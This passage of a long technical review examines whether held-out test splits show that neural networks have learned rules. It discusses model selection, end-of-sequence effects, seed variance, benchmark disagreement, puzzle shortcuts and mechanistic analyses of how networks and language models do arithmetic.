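| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. Colored MNIST seems well suited to it, because the colour of each digit helps to predict the label, but the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

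IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked the settings on the test domain. Its lead was only about 2 points when they picked them by leaving out each training domain in turn, and it had no lead when they used further examples from the training domains. The 20 candidates evidently included better networks that they did not identify with the usual validation data. The likely reason, given in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), is that the validation data contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. IRM's score of 51.8% is therefore low partly because the wrong network was picked.

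Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept selection on the test domain as a fair benchmark. On most of the other collections, the selection method made little difference. In 45,900 training runs, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under the same selection method. They conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings.

### Knowing when to stop

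A model that writes its answer one token at a time must also predict where the answer ends, by producing an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A length split tests this prediction along with the rule. Lake and Baroni had already found that networks stopped too early on SCAN. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) asked in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* whether learning to predict the end also makes the rest of the answer worse.

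The experimenters trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the training examples ended with an end-of-sequence token. In the test, both networks generated output past the correct length, and the experimenters cut it at the best place, so neither network could lose marks for stopping at the wrong time.

One task was to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets of two types. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. An answer counted as correct if the network gave the right type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to closing brackets. All the networks were perfect at the training lengths, but on the longer strings those trained with the end token scored 60% to 68%, while those trained without it scored 86% to 98%. In the networks trained with the end token, the internal state shifted steadily with the position in the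 string. This shift helps to predict the end of a string at familiar lengths, but in longer strings it moved the state into regions not covered in training.

On SCAN, Newman and colleagues also varied the length of the longest training answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Longest training answer | Network decides when to stop | Correct length imposed | Correct length imposed, no end token in training |
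|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 22 actions | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| Recurrent | 26 actions | 61 | 71 | 83 |
| Recurrent | 40 actions | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Transformer | 22 actions | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Transformer | 26 actions | 0 | 76 | 82 |
| Transformer | 40 actions | 0 | 97 | 100 |

The Transformer's main problem was stopping too early, since forcing its answers to the right length recovered most of the lost accuracy. The recurrent network trained on answers of up to 22 actions gained almost no accuracy from this. Once the end token became the most likely choice, the network's internal state stopped changing, and it repeated the last action or wrote unrelated ones.

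A model without an end token is of little use by itself, so Csordás and colleagues kept the token and gave a Universal Transformer relative position encodings instead of absolute ones. After training on answers of up to 26 actions, it scored 100% on the longer ones and correctly predicted when to stop. After training on answers of up to 22 actions, it scored only 20%. A network would get the same score if it handled length perfectly but failed on the 80% of test commands that combine a verb with "around" and "thrice". Csordás and colleagues also attribute the remaining errors to new combinations.

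The end token mattered less in translation from German to English. A recurrent network trained on sentences of at most ten tokens scored 1.75 on longer sentences in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Imposing the best length raised this to 4.64, and leaving the token out of training raised it to 5.14, but both were far below the scores on short sentences, which were above 25. Leaving out the token did not consistently help across all the translation experiments. Newman and colleagues suspect that real sentences contain other clues to their length.

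Benchmark designers can remove some side tasks in advance. Keysers and colleagues replaced the names in CFQ with placeholders so that a network would not also have to recognise names and copy their database codes. Output limits caused a similar problem in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, where a model could not write out long solutions no matter what it had learned.

### Identical training, different networks

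Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured its effect in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. All the runs began from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

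The networks were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to reveal whether a network relies on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will predict that it does.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs with shared words in a different arrangement, where the second sentence doesn't follow | 5% | 55% |
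| Of these, pairs that swap subject and object | 0.0% | 66.2% |

A team that trained BERT once could have reported either complete failure or modest success on the swapped sentences, and the MNLI score would not have shown which result to expect. Random guessing scores 50% on HANS, so even the best of the 100 runs did not handle these sentences reliably. The networks' scores were fairly consistent on the other five main categories of HANS.

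The runs seem to have reached two kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who examined the training error of networks whose weights lay between those of two runs. The runs that did relatively well on shared-word sentences and the runs that failed on them were in separate low-error regions.

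Some differences between runs come only from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a smaller task. The smaller BERT's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test examples. For the larger BERT, it would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between the trained models. Noise of this size can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

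Averages over a few runs can also hide a design that sometimes succeeds. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a small number did well. If 10% of runs generalise, five runs will all fail 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. In the original COGS code, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy to 2.5%.

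### Two rules that fit the same examples

In the size split of the addition task, every training sum is below 100. A network could fit this data by adding the two numbers, or by adding them and keeping only the last two digits. Both rules give 89 for 58 + 31, and they agree on all 5,050 training pairs. For 60 + 55, the first rule gives 115 and the second gives 15, and they disagree on all 4,950 test pairs. A network that had learned the second rule perfectly would get every training pair right and score 0% on the test.

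Linguists and computer scientists have built this ambiguity into an experiment on English questions. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "has", to the front. Two rules fit many sentences:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the auxiliary of the main clause |
|---|---|---|
| The dog can swim. | Can the dog swim? | Can the dog swim? |
| The dog can see the cat that has slept. | Can the dog see the cat that has slept? | Can the dog see the cat that has slept? |
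| The dog that has slept can swim. | Has the dog that slept can swim? | Can the dog that has slept swim? |

Only the second rule is correct for English. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of the dataset in which all 100,000 training examples and 10,000 ordinary test examples fit both rules. Another 10,000 test examples fit only the second rule. The network's score on these shows its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer one rule when the data allow several.

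The rule a network favours can differ between training runs. McCoy and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained six types of network 100 times each. Some types favoured the same rule in every run, while others strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest.

The training data can also influence which rule a network learns without fully determining it. Networks in these experiments must copy some statements unchanged, so the data can include sentences like "The dog that has slept can swim" without showing how to turn them into questions. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that networks were more likely to follow the rule based on sentence structure when sentences with a clause in the middle were more common in the training data. Where the two rules competed, training was unstable and the results varied between random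 seeds.

A network's wrong answers can show which rule it learned, which the score alone does not reveal. A network that consistently writes "Has the dog that slept can swim?" has generalised, but by moving the first auxiliary to the front instead of the main clause's auxiliary. If its errors fit neither rule, it may have learned no general rule.

Testing people on the same examples can help to decide whether it is reasonable to expect a network to learn the intended rule. If people are divided between two rules, it is hard to fault a network for choosing either. If nearly everyone chooses the intended rule, a network that chooses the other one lacks a preference that people have. The comparison doesn't show whether people were born with this preference or acquired it from experience, and the other rule still fits the data.

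A comparison with people is also informative only if they can't rely on what they already know. English speakers, for example, can already form questions. Lake and Baroni avoided this problem by teaching participants invented words, though the participants still had years of practice with language.

Some tasks have correct answers that don't depend on the training data or on human preferences. "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer", whatever MNLI contains. A network that predicts it does because the sentences share words is wrong, even if its training examples gave it little reason to predict otherwise.

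### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* tested this in 2023 with six models and 18 splits of four data sets. Programs generated two of the data sets, SCAN and COGS. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, contain questions that people wrote and that models must translate into database queries.

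The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the six models. BART is a pretrained language model like T5, and Neural-BTG is a network designed for compositional tasks.

| Model | COGS | SCAN, "jump" | GeoQuery, length | Spider, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 21.3 | 0.4 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Transformer | 56.1 | 0.1 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| T5 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| BART | 78.6 | 0.4 | 36.1 | 7.4 |
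| Neural-BTG | 2.8 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |

BART came close to T5 on COGS but scored almost nothing on "jump" and was the worst of the five on Spider. Neural-BTG's zero on "jump" is weak evidence about how it handles new combinations, because it got only 12.3% on a random split of SCAN.

The agreement between two rankings can be measured with Kendall's τ. Six models form 15 pairs. If two benchmarks put A of these pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

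τ = (A − D) / 15

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Between different splits, τ averaged 0.22, so about 61% of model pairs were in the same order on both splits, compared with 50% by chance. Between different training runs on the same split, it averaged 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7.

The type of split did not explain the disagreement. Agreement averaged 0.38 between splits of one data set by different methods, and 0.32 between splits of different data sets by the same method. For length splits, the average across the four data sets was only 0.16. Agreement was higher among the data sets that people wrote (0.54) than among the generated ones (0.22). Even replacing certain words with meaningless strings changed the rankings. On SCAN's "turn left" split, τ between the original and the altered version was below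 0.3, although the new combinations had the same structure.

With six models, reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.13, so individual values are imprecise. Many models also scored near zero on SCAN, where small differences can decide the order. However, the study found no relation between how hard the splits were and how closely their rankings agreed. A low score on one of these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a general ability to combine familiar parts. It may reflect the vocabulary, the answer format or another feature of that data set.

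### Controls

Dhar and colleagues list safeguards that researchers have proposed, including repeated training runs and separate sets for tuning and development. Other controls follow from the experiments above.

| Possible cause of the low score | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network can't do the task at all | Test the same network on a random split | It fails there too |
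| Poor choice of settings | Train for a long, fixed time and choose settings on a different held-out set | The score rises while ordinary validation accuracy stays the same |
| A side task | Impose the correct length, replace names or simplify the answer format | The score rises although the rule is unchanged |
| Chance | Train about 30 times and report every score | Some runs succeed |
| Ambiguous training data | Compare the errors with rival rules, then add a few examples that only the intended rule fits | The errors follow a rival rule, and a few examples correct them |
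| Peculiarities of the benchmark | Use a second data set, or the same one with different words | The model does well there |

Researchers can add only a few examples to resolve an ambiguity, or the network will train on the combinations the split was meant to withhold.

Few published failures have passed all these checks. The failures on CFQ's most distant splits pass several, since the networks did well on a random split and repeated experiments gave similar average scores. But T5 did much better on the distant splits with a simpler answer format, so producing the original format caused much of its failure.

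## Does a high score on a held-out split show that a model has learned the rule?

A high score on a held-out split does not by itself show that a network has learned the rule, because a network that has learned something else may also score well. The same shortcut may work in both the training and test sets. The test may cover only part of the rule's domain, as when a network passes on two-digit numbers but is never tested on three-digit ones. The network may also use a mechanism that works on the held-out examples but fails on slightly different ones. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a network has learned the rule when a network that hadn't learned it would be less likely to score as well.

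### Solving a puzzle without seeing it

RAVEN, the 2019 collection of puzzles similar to the Procedurally Generated Matrices, contained a shortcut of this kind. Its generator made each of a puzzle's seven wrong options by changing one property of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is a large black triangle, and the wrong options change its size twice, its colour twice and its shape three times. Six of the eight options are then large, six are black and five are triangles. A network can find the answer by choosing the most common value of each property, without looking at the grid. Networks trained on the options alone scored far above chance.

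Holding out a rule would not have exposed this shortcut, because the program builds the wrong options the same way for every rule. A network that compares only the options would also do well on puzzles with a rule it wasn't trained on.

Sheng Hu and colleagues repaired the puzzles in 2021 and called the new version I-RAVEN. Their program starts from the correct picture and changes one property to make a second picture. It then changes another property in both, which gives four pictures, and a third property in all four, which gives eight. Each value of a changed property now occurs in exactly four options, so counting no longer helps. The accuracy of networks given only the options fell to about chance.

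### A perfect score from moving whole rows and columns

A network can also reach a perfect score because its designers built in a restriction that happens to suit the test. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, set out to produce such a case. In their Translate task, a network receives a picture of one coloured object on a black canvas, plus an instruction to move the object six pixels up or left. It must draw the result, and one wrong pixel makes the answer wrong. The size and position of the object vary at random, while the other properties follow this split:

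| Set | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Training | Red square up, red square left, red cross up, blue square up |
| Distance 1 | Blue cross up, blue square left, red cross left |
| Distance 2 | Blue cross left |

The distance is the number of properties in which a test combination differs from the closest training combination. The distance-2 test is a demanding combination split because no two of the properties "blue", "cross" and "left" occur together in training. A second task, Rotate, has the same design but turns the object by 90° or 180°.

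On Translate, a standard Transformer got about 40% of the distance-1 pictures right and none at distance 2. Two other standard networks also scored zero at distance 2, as did a model designed to represent objects separately. That model got only about three quarters of the familiar combinations right, so its failure on new ones is weaker evidence. One network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed themselves, the axial pointer linear network (APLN), scored 100% at both distances.

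The APLN can only copy pixels from the input. For each row of the output, it selects an input row to copy, and then it does the same for columns. This suits Translate, because copying every column from six places to the right moves the object six pixels to the left. It doesn't generally suit a quarter turn, which makes rows into columns. On Rotate, the APLN solved some distance-1 pictures, but neither it nor any of the other networks showed meaningful generalisation overall.

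The last layer copies pixels, so Dimitriadis and Samothrakis could trace each output pixel to its source. A network that had learned to pick out an object and move it should shift the object's pixels and leave the canvas pixels in place. They measured how far the actual shifts were from this ideal, as a fraction of the error from shuffling all the pixels at random. On Translate, the APLN moved the object's pixels correctly, but its error for canvas pixels was in most cases about half the random level. A hand-written program that finds and moves the object had zero error for both kinds of pixel. The APLN had been moving the black background along with the object, which is invisible when the whole background is black.

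They conclude that the APLN succeeded because of a bias they had engineered, and that good scores on such splits are not enough to establish compositional learning. The first conclusion is secure because the APLN can only move whole lines. Calling its features wrong requires further argument. Translate never shows two objects, so nothing in training or testing distinguishes "move the object" from "move everything", and both rules give the correct answer for every picture in the task. If a canvas had a second object in the same columns, the APLN would have to move that object too, so such a test could have revealed the difference from the answers alone.

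### An algorithm recovered from the weights

Researchers can sometimes work out a small network's method from its weights, though they can rarely identify a network's method from its last layer. The clearest case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly got all the training pairs right, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

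Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. It uses several circles at once. On circle k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/P and P is the modulus. The method is easier to follow with P = 7, where 5 + 4 should give 2:

1. On the first circle, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
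2. It combines these with the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. This is the position of the number 2, at 102.9°.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others.
4. It adds up the scores from the different circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

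| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but it leaves little room for error when P is large. With 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1 on a single circle and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. The main network in the study used five circles.

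To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The circular method therefore accounted for the correct answers, and the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

The same analysis showed that the network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built the circular method, although test accuracy hardly changed. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, then removed the memorised answers, and the test score rose. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution had hampered the general one until then. A researcher who relied on the test score at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised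 the training pairs.

In this experiment, the network was tested on a random split and had learned a real rule. GPT-2 also scored 100% on a random split of ordinary addition, but it failed when Hu and colleagues removed a block of neighbouring sums from the training data. In the modular experiment, numbers enter the network as 113 unrelated symbols, so at the start it has no information about which numbers are neighbours. Even a learner that knew the order could not have relied on averaging neighbours, because with 30% of the pairs in training, only 17% of test pairs have both neighbours in training along a row or a column of the addition table. A score near 100% on the modular task was therefore fairly good evidence of a general method even before anyone examined the weights, though it could not have identified the method.

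The network's solution is general only within its domain. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) point out in *Arithmetic with Language Models* that it doesn't carry over to other moduli, whereas a program that takes the modulus as an input would. They regard the solution as a numerical approximation to the equations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

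Inspection can also miss a rule that a network has learned. Networks learn modular multiplication too, but they seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had used the wrong mathematical transform, and that the right one shows the network converting multiplication into addition. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. So the network can look up the exponents, add them on a circle and convert back. An analysis that finds no tidy algorithm is therefore only weak evidence that a network has none.

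### How language models add and subtract

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are harder to isolate. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They asked short questions such as "226 − 68 =" and tested whether each component mattered by replacing its activity with its activity on a different question and checking whether the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers.

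Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. One such neuron cannot determine the answer alone, but several together can. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 130 to 165, and a third for answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct result, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of partial rules a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

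They then switched off all the neurons of one type. On questions that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. It fell by less on other questions. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. When they switched off neurons of all the types relevant to a particular question, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

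Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine heuristics rather than using a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Consistent with this, questions that Llama3-8B got wrong involved slightly more heuristic neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was weaker. A held-out split might not detect these heuristics, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 also works for pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training. Nikankin and colleagues caution that people defined the types of heuristic, and that a model that processes digits separately might work differently from the models they studied, which process numbers such as 226 as one token.

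Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. They propose that the models combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum, much as the small Transformer adds angles.

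To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers, researchers gave it a question with one number changed, then inserted a helix fitted to the original number. On addition, this restored most of the support for the original answer, 7.21 units compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's complete internal state. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same internal state, so models probably use other structure for those tasks.

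The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 10 would be active for answers ending in 8, and one that responds to the line would be active for a range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism. The models' errors also limit the sense in which they can be said to use an algorithm. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Even if GPT-J adds by rotating helices, it does so too imprecisely to be reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break in GPT-J's number representations at 100, so its method for two-digit numbers may not work the same way for larger ones.

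Work on newer models has not settled the question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). A review of the paper describes components that work like entries in a lookup table. One responds to a pair of numbers, one ending in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The reviewer counts this as a learned heuristic, but *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites the same study among the evidence for structured, algorithmic mechanisms. It also says that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models "remains open".

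Researchers in 2026 have also asked whether a model reuses one mechanism in different settings. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as months. But *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a set of components shared across simple text prompts failed on word problems and program code. A model could therefore pass a held-out test written in symbols using a mechanism that is not sufficient for the same sum in a word problem. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026, and the analyses mostly cover answers given without written working.

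### Holding out regions of binary arithmetic

Maltoni and Ferrara tried to separate computation from recall mainly by choosing what to withhold. They trained a small Transformer to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 127, written as seven binary digits (bits) each. This gives 16,384 pairs for each operation, and they always withheld 4,096 of them, in one of three ways:

- at random
- as a region of similar strings, made up of the pairs that differ in the fewest bits from 1010101 and 0101010
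- as a region of similar values, made up of the pairs in which both numbers are between 32 and 95

The second and third regions are very different, because numbers close in value can look unlike each other in binary. For example, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000. The table gives the percentage of withheld problems answered with every bit correct, averaged over five runs.

| Withheld pairs | Addition | Multiplication |
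|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 98.9 |
| Similar strings | 100 | 97.5 |
| Similar values | 93.7 | 94.3 |

The network can't have produced these results by recalling stored answers. In the middle of the value region, the nearest training pair is 32 steps away, so copying its answer would give the wrong sum. Maltoni and Ferrara also replaced the correct sums with random strings, which a network can only memorise. The network had learned 87.8% of these after 1,000 passes through the data, whereas it learned real addition in fewer than 50 passes. So it probably didn't learn addition by storing each pair separately, though it could still have stored patterns shared by many pairs.

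Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the network converts the bits into internal quantities, estimates the result from those quantities and converts it back into bits. This would explain why withholding similar values did more harm than withholding similar strings, since the estimate would be least reliable where nearby values are missing. They also measured distances between the network's internal representations. For addition, in the first layer of the part that writes the answer, these distances had a correlation of 0.25 with distance in value and 0.96 with the number of differing bits. By the third layer, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.61, respectively.

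The difference in accuracy between the two regions has another possible explanation. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose first two bits are 01 or 10, so withholding the value region removes every pair in which both numbers begin with 01 or 10. This makes it a combination split on the leading bits. Withholding the region of similar strings removes no such combination completely. A network that worked on bits and never used quantities could therefore also do worse on the value region, because the combinations of leading bits there are new. The internal correlations independently support Maltoni and Ferrara's account, but the accuracies alone are consistent with both explanations.

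On either account, the network had learned something more general than a list of sums but less reliable than column addition. It did much better than GPT-2 did on a far smaller block, but it had simpler inputs and wrote its answers in reverse order, which makes carrying easier. Its training data included every corner of the grid, so the experiment provides little evidence of how it would handle numbers above 127, which would need an eighth bit.

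### Exact on part of a domain

The distinction between learning a rule and memorising examples fits a few cases well. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of mechanism matter for the loss in modular addition, one that memorises and one that generalises. Researchers can therefore identify the generalising mechanism in modular addition and measure its contribution separately.

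Elsewhere, memorisation and rule-following are harder to separate, partly because rules themselves contain memorised parts. A person who adds in columns remembers that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and carries 1. In binary, all there is to memorise is a table with eight rows, one for each combination of two bits and a carry. Column addition is a rule for numbers of any length because its procedure applies this table to each column and passes on the carry. The lookup entries in Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore belong to a general method or to a collection of special cases. To find out which, researchers would have to establish how the model combines the entries and whether this still works for longer numbers.

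A mechanism can also be exact on one set of inputs and useless outside it. The circular method is correct for all 12,769 pairs modulo 113, including the 70% left out of training, but the network has no input for the number 113. The APLN's method is correct for every canvas with one object. Both methods do more than memorise the training examples, but neither covers everything a person would probably mean by "addition" or "moving an object". Saying which inputs a mechanism gets right is more informative than classifying it as a rule or as memory.

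Inspecting a network can help researchers choose those inputs. Once they know that a network moves whole columns, they can test it with two objects. If a model's representation of numbers changes at 100, they can compare sums above and below 100. These tests target inputs where a particular mechanism should fail, so passing them is better evidence that the model has learned the rule than passing a split designed before anyone knew how the network worked.
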